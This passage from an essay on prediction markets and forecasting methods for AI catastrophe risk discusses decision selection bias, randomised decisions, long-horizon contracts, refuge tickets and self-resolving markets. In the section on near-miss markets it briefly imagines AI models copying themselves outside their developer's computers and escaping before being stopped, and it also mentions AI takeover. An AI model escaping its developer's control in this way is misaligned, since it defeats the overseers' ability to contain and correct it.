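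The Manifold article defends futarchy differently. It compares the coin test to gerrymandering, a real flaw that careful design can limit, and points out that the test needs exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation and a market that decides alone. The revelation is the least artificial of these for AI, because a dangerous test result or a serious accident could easily arrive between the first trade and the vote. The article also describes how Manifold's traders used decision markets to play rock paper scissors against one user and won 4–3. The author doubts that this tells us much, and a side that guessed at random would win such a match half the time.

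### Forecasting tomorrow's prices

Scott Alexander's remedy is to run the usual conditional markets, then add a second layer in which traders predict what the first markets' prices will be on the day before the decision. On 30 January 2026, Hanson added a note to his post saying that Alexander thinks he has a solution, almost certainly this one, which appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that month.

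His example is an election in which the Democrat would add three percentage points more to GDP than the Republican. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would help the economy whoever won and would also help the Republican win, so ordinary conditional prices show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points. By election eve everyone knows whether oil has been found, so the gap between the conditional prices is three points either way. The average of the possible election-eve prices therefore shows the full three points today.

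The same method works for a pause if the danger becomes public before the vote. The eve-of-vote prices would be 20% with a pause and 40% without one in a dangerous world, and 2% and 4% in a safe one. Someone predicting those prices today would say 11% and 22%, which are the causal figures. If only officials know about the danger, the eve-of-vote prices will be 16.4% and 11.2%, and the second layer will accurately predict prices that don't measure the pause's effect. Alexander admits that hidden information could defeat his method, though he suspects this may be a silly edge case. It seems to be a central case for AI, because labs and governments hold so much of the evidence privately.

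Another advantage of his second-layer contracts is that they would pay out on the eve of the vote whether or not the pause passed, so traders wouldn't face an almost certain refund. But traders would be betting on the price of a thinly traded contract, which a determined person could manipulate for a day.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

Random decisions remove the bias even when officials keep secrets. Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, since failing to make a planned change usually does less harm than making an unplanned one. He expects these rejections to give good estimates of what happens without the change.

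One of his readers objected that prices would have to be conditional on the random draw. The pause example shows that the reader was right. If 5% of accepted pauses are rejected at random, the ordinary "no pause" price rises only from 11.2% to 12.2%, because in most worlds without a pause, officials still saw no need for one. A contract that stands only if officials accept a pause and the draw then rejects it would trade at 32.8%. Comparing that with the "pause" price of 16.4% correctly shows that a pause halves the risk in the worlds where officials would choose one. But that contract has only a 2.5% chance of standing, so traders have little reason to study it.

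Hanson's assumption about losses also fails here, because a change that isn't made might have prevented a disaster. In the example, his 5% rule adds about 4,100 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill a million people.

Dynomight's own version uses a 20-sided die. On any roll from 1 to 19, the bets are void and the government can decide however it likes, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the government decides by coin flip. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* offers much the same scheme as a defence of futarchy, with a 99.9% chance that the bets are void. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the option you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen.) The scheme yields causal prices, and in the example it would add only about 27 expected deaths. But since it works by adding randomness, it doesn't show that ordinary decision markets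 are free of the flaw.

The post also argues that real governments are erratic enough for prices to reflect some of a policy's effect already. But some randomness may not be enough. In the pause example, officials fail to pause in one dangerous world out of five, and the price difference still has the wrong sign.

To make traders care about a 0.1% chance that their bets will stand, the sponsor would increase its subsidy from $10,000 to $10 million. For about $10,010, an insurer might cover the risk of having to pay the larger sum. Alternatively, an exchange could run 1,000 markets on different decisions and let only one stand, so that traders could use the same money in all of them. A commenter objected that manipulation would be cheap when nearly every bet is refunded. The reply was that larger subsidies would reward honest traders just as much for correcting the price. But those traders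 would have to risk a thousand times their usual stake, and an AI company threatened with a pause could probably find more money than they could.

Randomization also only works if the decision-maker agrees to it. The US government can't get prices that measure the effect of a Chinese AI pause unless the Chinese government agrees to randomize its decision.

A government would struggle to defend even a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding on a national pause by coin toss. It could more easily publish its evidence, set a date for the vote and read the prices the day before. It might also borrow Hanson's idea for elections, in which bets stand only if the vote is nearly tied. The outcome of a pause vote decided by one vote is close to random, and no official has to act at random. But the price would apply only to closely divided legislatures, and a pause that passed by one vote might not last. Random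 decisions suit smaller, frequent choices, such as which of several similar AI models should get an extra audit before release.

### Putting the causal question to an AI

Alexander also suggests asking an AI forecaster what a policy would cause, which requires no bets. According to Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch added a feature for this after he sent it a draft of his article.

The feature is a prompt added to FutureSearch's ordinary forecaster. It tells the AI to imagine advising the decision maker in person, shortly before the decision, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. Each forecast should include other people's reactions, such as further donors a grant might attract. FutureSearch's guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends the feature whenever the user controls the condition.

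FutureSearch says the forecasts are causal only if one specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity choosing whether to fund an application fits these conditions well. A pause passed by Congress fails them because hundreds of legislators share the decision, no date is set and they could repeal the law. FutureSearch says it has not solved this problem in its own pause example. An agency head with the power to order a pause this week would come closer to meeting the conditions.

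Users also give up the ability to check the answers. FutureSearch's track record comes from ordinary forecasts, and it judged the new feature by reading the AI's reasoning. Scoring causal answers against events could make them worse. In the pause example, suppose an AI correctly put the risk of catastrophe at 11% with an imposed pause and 22% without one. Catastrophes would follow 16.4% of pauses and 11.2% of decisions not to pause, so the AI would score better by giving those misleading conditional figures. Testers could avoid this by asking about randomised trials whose results nobody has seen yet, but success at predicting medical or economic trials might not carry over to AI catastrophes.

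Abaluck concedes that causal forecasts matter more for choosing a rule, but his trigger uses conditional forecasts, which could stop it from working. In the example, the forecast risk if development continues is 11.2%, because continuing suggests that officials saw no reason to stop. The risk of continuing regardless of what officials saw is 22%. A trigger set at 15% would therefore not fire when it should. Evaluators with access to the labs might avoid this mistake by finding out which world they are in, and would then report a risk of 40% or 4%.

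## Contracts on catastrophes and distant dates

In the licence rule example, almost everyone would survive the incident, and the contracts would pay out soon after 2030. With a contract on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, traders would have to tie up their money for more than seventy years, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to collect the winnings. A lesser catastrophe would leave survivors to pay, but they might not agree on whether AI had caused it. Solving one of these three problems often does not solve the others.

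### What traders would pay

Suppose a trader thinks a catastrophe has probability p. Let v be what a dollar would be worth to her afterwards, compared with a dollar now, and assume that a dollar keeps its present worth if nothing happens. She pays q for a contract that returns $1 after the catastrophe. She has a chance p of gaining 1 − q dollars that are each worth only v, and a chance 1 − p of losing q dollars at their full worth. If she is risk-neutral, the most she will pay is the price at which the two balance:

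pv(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, so q = pv/(pv + 1 − p).

| Policy | Believed risk | Worth of a dollar afterwards | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier policy | 20% | 0.1 | 2.4 cents |
| Safer policy | 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 cents |
| Safer policy that also softens the aftermath | 10% | 0.3 | 3.2 cents |
| Either policy, if nobody survives | 20% or 10% | 0 | 0 |

When v is the same under both policies, the prices are far too low to read as probabilities, but they still rank the policies correctly. The ranking can fail when v differs between the policies. A law that cut the risk and also stocked food and protected bank records would raise v by making money more useful after a disaster, so its contract could cost more than the riskier policy's. In this example, that happens when a dollar after the disaster is worth more than 2.25 times as much under the safer policy as under the riskier one.

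If v is zero, a trader who is 90% sure of extinction will pay the same for "yes" as one who thinks it impossible. A reader of a list of AI doom markets that Kendiukhov created on Manifold called many of them "mana-weighted polls" (mana is the site's play money). People can still buy "yes" to express a view, but they have no prospect of profit.

Someone who believes the risk of doom is 20% could instead take her winnings first, receiving $100 now and repaying $125 plus interest if the world survives. But the lender may never get his money back unless she saves enough to repay him, which leaves her little gain from the bet.

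### Waiting until 2100

At 4% interest, a dollar guaranteed at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. This discount applies even if the disaster would leave money as useful as before. A trader who thinks the risk is 20% would pay at most 1.1 cents for "yes" and 4.4 cents for "no", so she would not trade at any "yes" price between 1.1 and 95.6 cents.

Page and Clemen (2013) modelled traders whose stakes earn no interest and found that those whose beliefs are close to the price abstain. In real trading data on distant events, they found that prices were too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones. Betting against an unlikely outcome ties up the most money, so few people push its price down. For an unlikely catastrophe, this bias raises the price while the low value of money after the catastrophe reduces it, and an outsider can't tell how far the two effects cancel out.

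Even a one-year wait can distort a contract's price. In 2025 people staked $3.3 million on the exchange Polymarket on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) gives the return on "no", which corresponds to a "yes" price of about 5 cents a year ahead. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* reports that the trader Jesse Richardson attributes such prices to the time value of money. Another trader, quoted in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, thinks this explains only part of the price, and that Polymarket's rewards for people who post offers explain the rest. A legislator who saw a contract on an AI catastrophe priced at 5 cents would have trouble telling whether the price reflected a 5% risk or the cost of tying up money.

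Paying interest on the stakes would help, but it matters how the exchange does it. Antweiler proposes in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) that the operator invest the stakes in a diversified portfolio. At a 4% return, each dollar would grow to about $18.20 by 2100, which is worth $1 today when discounted at the same rate. If the winner received all of it, a trader who believed the risk was 20% could again pay up to 20 cents.

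Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* reports that Kalshi pays 3.25% interest on all positions, while Polymarket pays 4% on a few markets. But traders may earn that interest only on the current value of their contracts. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives the example of a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each. If the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250, although she paid $500.

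This makes a large difference over 74 years. Suppose "yes" trades at 2 cents when the true risk is 20%, and the price stays wrong until 2100. Under Antweiler's plan, a buyer's expected gain is worth 18 cents today. If she instead receives 4% on the market value, her expected gain is worth only 1 cent today. The interest nearly covers her cost of waiting, but the prize is still only one dollar in 2100.

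### Ruling on what happened

If an epidemic kills a million people and investigators suspect that the attackers used an AI model, somebody has to decide which traders get paid. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, lists a named arbiter, a network of reporters and a vote as the usual ways to decide. An exchange could also settle a contract automatically once it has traded above 99 cents for long enough. In the epidemic case, an arbiter would need records from the lab that built the model, and voters might hold contracts that depend on the result.

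A market's detailed wording matters more than its title. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) explains that the payout on Polymarket depends on named sources, end dates, edge cases and later clarifications. A market can also be ruled "unknown", which pays 50 cents per share to each side. If investigators couldn't agree and an AI catastrophe market was ruled "unknown", someone who had bought a contract at 12 cents would make 38 cents.

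A policy can also change how easily people recognise an AI incident. Suppose the licence rule cuts the true risk from 20% to 12%, but also makes labs keep records, so arbiters identify 90% of qualifying incidents instead of 50%. The correct prices are then 10.8 cents with the rule and 10 cents without it. The rule looks slightly harmful because it makes AI's role easier to prove.

Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox made a private bet that deals with some of these difficulties. Fox writes in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that they disagreed about whether the first AI to control more computing power than human brains do would be based on emulations of those brains. The loser owes the value at settlement of $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 when the bet was made, so the stake grows while they wait. The bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for example because nobody can say which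 devices control which. This protects both men from an arbitrary ruling, but it cancels the bet in the strangest futures, which people disagree about most.

### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's refuge tickets replace money with something that would still be useful in a disaster. In *Refuge Markets* (2008), he imagined a shelter in a mine with enough food and power for years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs. An operator would auction tickets for the amateurs' places years ahead and let people trade them. Hanson expected the refuge to need a subsidy because ticket sales wouldn't cover its cost.

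A ticket's price also depends on interest rates, people's wealth and the local economy. His later post *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with an equally plain resort nearby, such as a shelter dug beneath a cheap airport hotel. Risk is measured by how many resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket for the same date. Interest rates and wealth affect both tickets, so their effects roughly cancel. A $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

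To compare policies, the operator would sell some tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a given policy, and others that are valid only if it doesn't. If refuge tickets trade for fewer resort tickets with the policy than without it, traders expect the policy to reduce the chance of serious disaster. This comparison is still subject to decision selection bias.

Suppose a place in a shelter during a disaster is worth 500 ordinary stays to someone who would otherwise die. If the chance of such a disaster on the ticket's dates is 0.2%, a refuge ticket should cost about twice as much as a resort ticket, because the protection is worth about as much as the stay. If the chance is 0.1%, it should cost about one and a half times as much.

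The method cannot detect disasters that would also kill the people inside the shelter. Suppose AI-designed pandemics that the shelter would keep out currently pose a 0.2% risk, and an AI takeover that nobody would survive poses another 0.2%. A policy that removed the takeover risk but raised the pandemic risk to 0.3% would lower the total from 0.4% to 0.3%. But the ticket ratio would rise from 2 to 2.5, making the policy look dangerous.

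Fox adds that holders need time to reach the shelter, and that people there must still honour the tickets. A critic of Hanson's first post expected those in power to seize them. Hanson replied in the later version that the prices work as long as tickets have a substantial chance of being honoured and that chance doesn't depend much on the policy. An AI policy that gave a government wide emergency powers might change that chance.

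### Near misses and other early signs

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* objects that even a working ticket market would do little to correct people's beliefs about extinction. Traders who overestimate the risk lose money steadily, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster. If the true risk is 1% a year, a trader who thinks it is close to zero has an 82% chance of going twenty years without losing a bet.

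The post suggests markets on near misses instead, such as meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon or accidents in biotechnology. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to collect their winnings, so traders can lose money by underestimating the risk as well as by overestimating it. An AI version might count the times a model copies itself outside its developer's computers before someone stops it.

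Such a market measures how often AI nearly causes a disaster, and a policy can change that without changing the risk of catastrophe. Better monitoring would reveal more escapes by AI models while making each less dangerous. Another rule might prevent nine in ten escapes by clumsy models but do nothing to stop the most capable model from escaping.

Other early signs have the same weakness. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend choosing signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with each other. The conditional trees study looked for similar questions about AI, and Abaluck would test his AI evaluators on nearer events. In each case, people can check whether the sign appeared, but they still have to judge how it is connected to catastrophe.

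Accuracy about the near future may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record on those questions gives a legislator no reason to prefer either extinction figure.

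### Betting on protective policies

People who fear extinction could also bet that a protective policy will pass, such as a US moratorium on new data centres or an AI agreement between the US and China. They would collect if the policy passed, and they would then be more likely to be alive to spend the money.

Suppose a trader gives a moratorium a 5% chance, and expects to survive with probability 90% if it passes and 50% if it doesn't. If money matters to her only when she survives, she breaks even on a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes at a price of 0.045/(0.045 + 0.475), or about 8.7 cents. She would pay more than 5 cents because she fears AI. But a trader with no such fear who gave the moratorium an 8.7% chance would pay the same, so we can't infer anyone's estimate of the risk from the price alone. Her fear also makes the price a worse forecast of whether the moratorium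 will pass.

The value of money may not follow survival so closely. A policy that led to safe and very capable AI might make most goods so cheap that winnings hardly mattered. Also, if a trader stakes $100 on the policy passing, the people on the other side gain $100 by blocking it, and the trader can't spend that money on campaigning.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say, so they can be paid without waiting for the event or having to survive it. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for forecasting the outcomes most accurately, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters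 most closely. A control group entered a random draw for the same prize.

The group rewarded for matching superforecasters and the group rewarded for matching events made about equally accurate median forecasts (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching events (p = 0.03). This difference matters for catastrophes because they lie at the extreme end of the range.

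In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 possible policies. The researchers told them to assume that each policy was adopted immediately and nothing else changed, which avoids decision selection bias. The teams did not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83 for 2020).

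Although the participants agreed with one another, their forecasts of pandemic deaths were too low. Their combined forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true beliefs.

Shared mistakes would be harder to discover in forecasts about AI, because there would be no death count at the end of the year to check them against. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. The median AI expert in the tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A forecaster paid to match the experts would therefore have reason to give a figure about eight times as high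 as one paid to match the superforecasters.

### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market pays traders according to later trades. The simplest kind bases the payment on the market's own price at a moment traders don't know in advance. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that traders will answer the question at face value, because the question is the only thing they all know the others are looking at. Their experiment had only six participants. A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets* (2020), found that self-resolving markets were practically as accurate as ordinary ones.

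*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, because such a contract is worth only what other traders will pay for it. Polymarket has already given people a reason to move a price by offering a second contract that paid if the odds of Christ's return in 2026 rose above 5%. Gizmodo reported that people who held this second contract were pushing up those odds to win.

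Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, make this harder. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last report, r, then decides most people's pay. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

b × [r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))].

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule, except that it pays according to the last report instead of whether the event happens. If b is $10,000, someone who raises the forecast from 12% to 15% gains about $169 if the last report is 20% and loses about $37 if it is 12%.

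The last few people receive a flat fee. Without them between her and the final report, a forecaster could earn more by lying. In the paper's example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% earns more by reporting 99% if her pay depends on the next person's report and that person knows little and believes her. With enough well-informed people between her and the final report, her lie has almost no effect on it, and honesty is her best strategy if she expects the others to be honest.

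This design avoids all three problems with catastrophe contracts. A sponsor could ask what would happen if someone imposed a pause, and no bet would be void. But the proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent of the others'. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the mechanism on real people.

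Forecasters of AI risk don't share a prior. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers two groups with different priors and points out how powerful the last trader is. Suppose half the forecasters think the risk is 1%, the other half think it is 20%, and neither half learns from the other. Someone who doesn't know which half will supply the last report does best by saying 10.5%, even though no forecaster believes that figure.

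A 2024 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, adds that these markets reward people only for anticipating what later traders will learn. If AI destroys humanity without warning, later traders will have learned nothing, so the market is biased against that scenario. The author still prefers good incentives for some scenarios to none, which seems reasonable if legislators know which dangers the price leaves out.

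### Asking without paying

Unpaid forecasts record what people say they believe. Forecasters have no payout whose value a catastrophe or a 74-year wait could reduce. But they also lose nothing by exaggerating, so someone who wants a pause in AI development could put the probability of catastrophe at 50% when she believes it is 10%.

The reciprocal scoring experiment gives a rough idea of how much paying for accuracy improves forecasts. Rewarding the public for accuracy improved the median score by about 0.19 standard deviations over the control group. The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey scored another 0.34 standard deviations above the rewarded public. They also received a higher fee and typically spent over two hours on the survey, compared with about 40 minutes for the public. For questions about extinction, finding careful people and paying for their time may therefore help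 more than a prize for accuracy, although the experiment tested only forecasts that resolved within a month.
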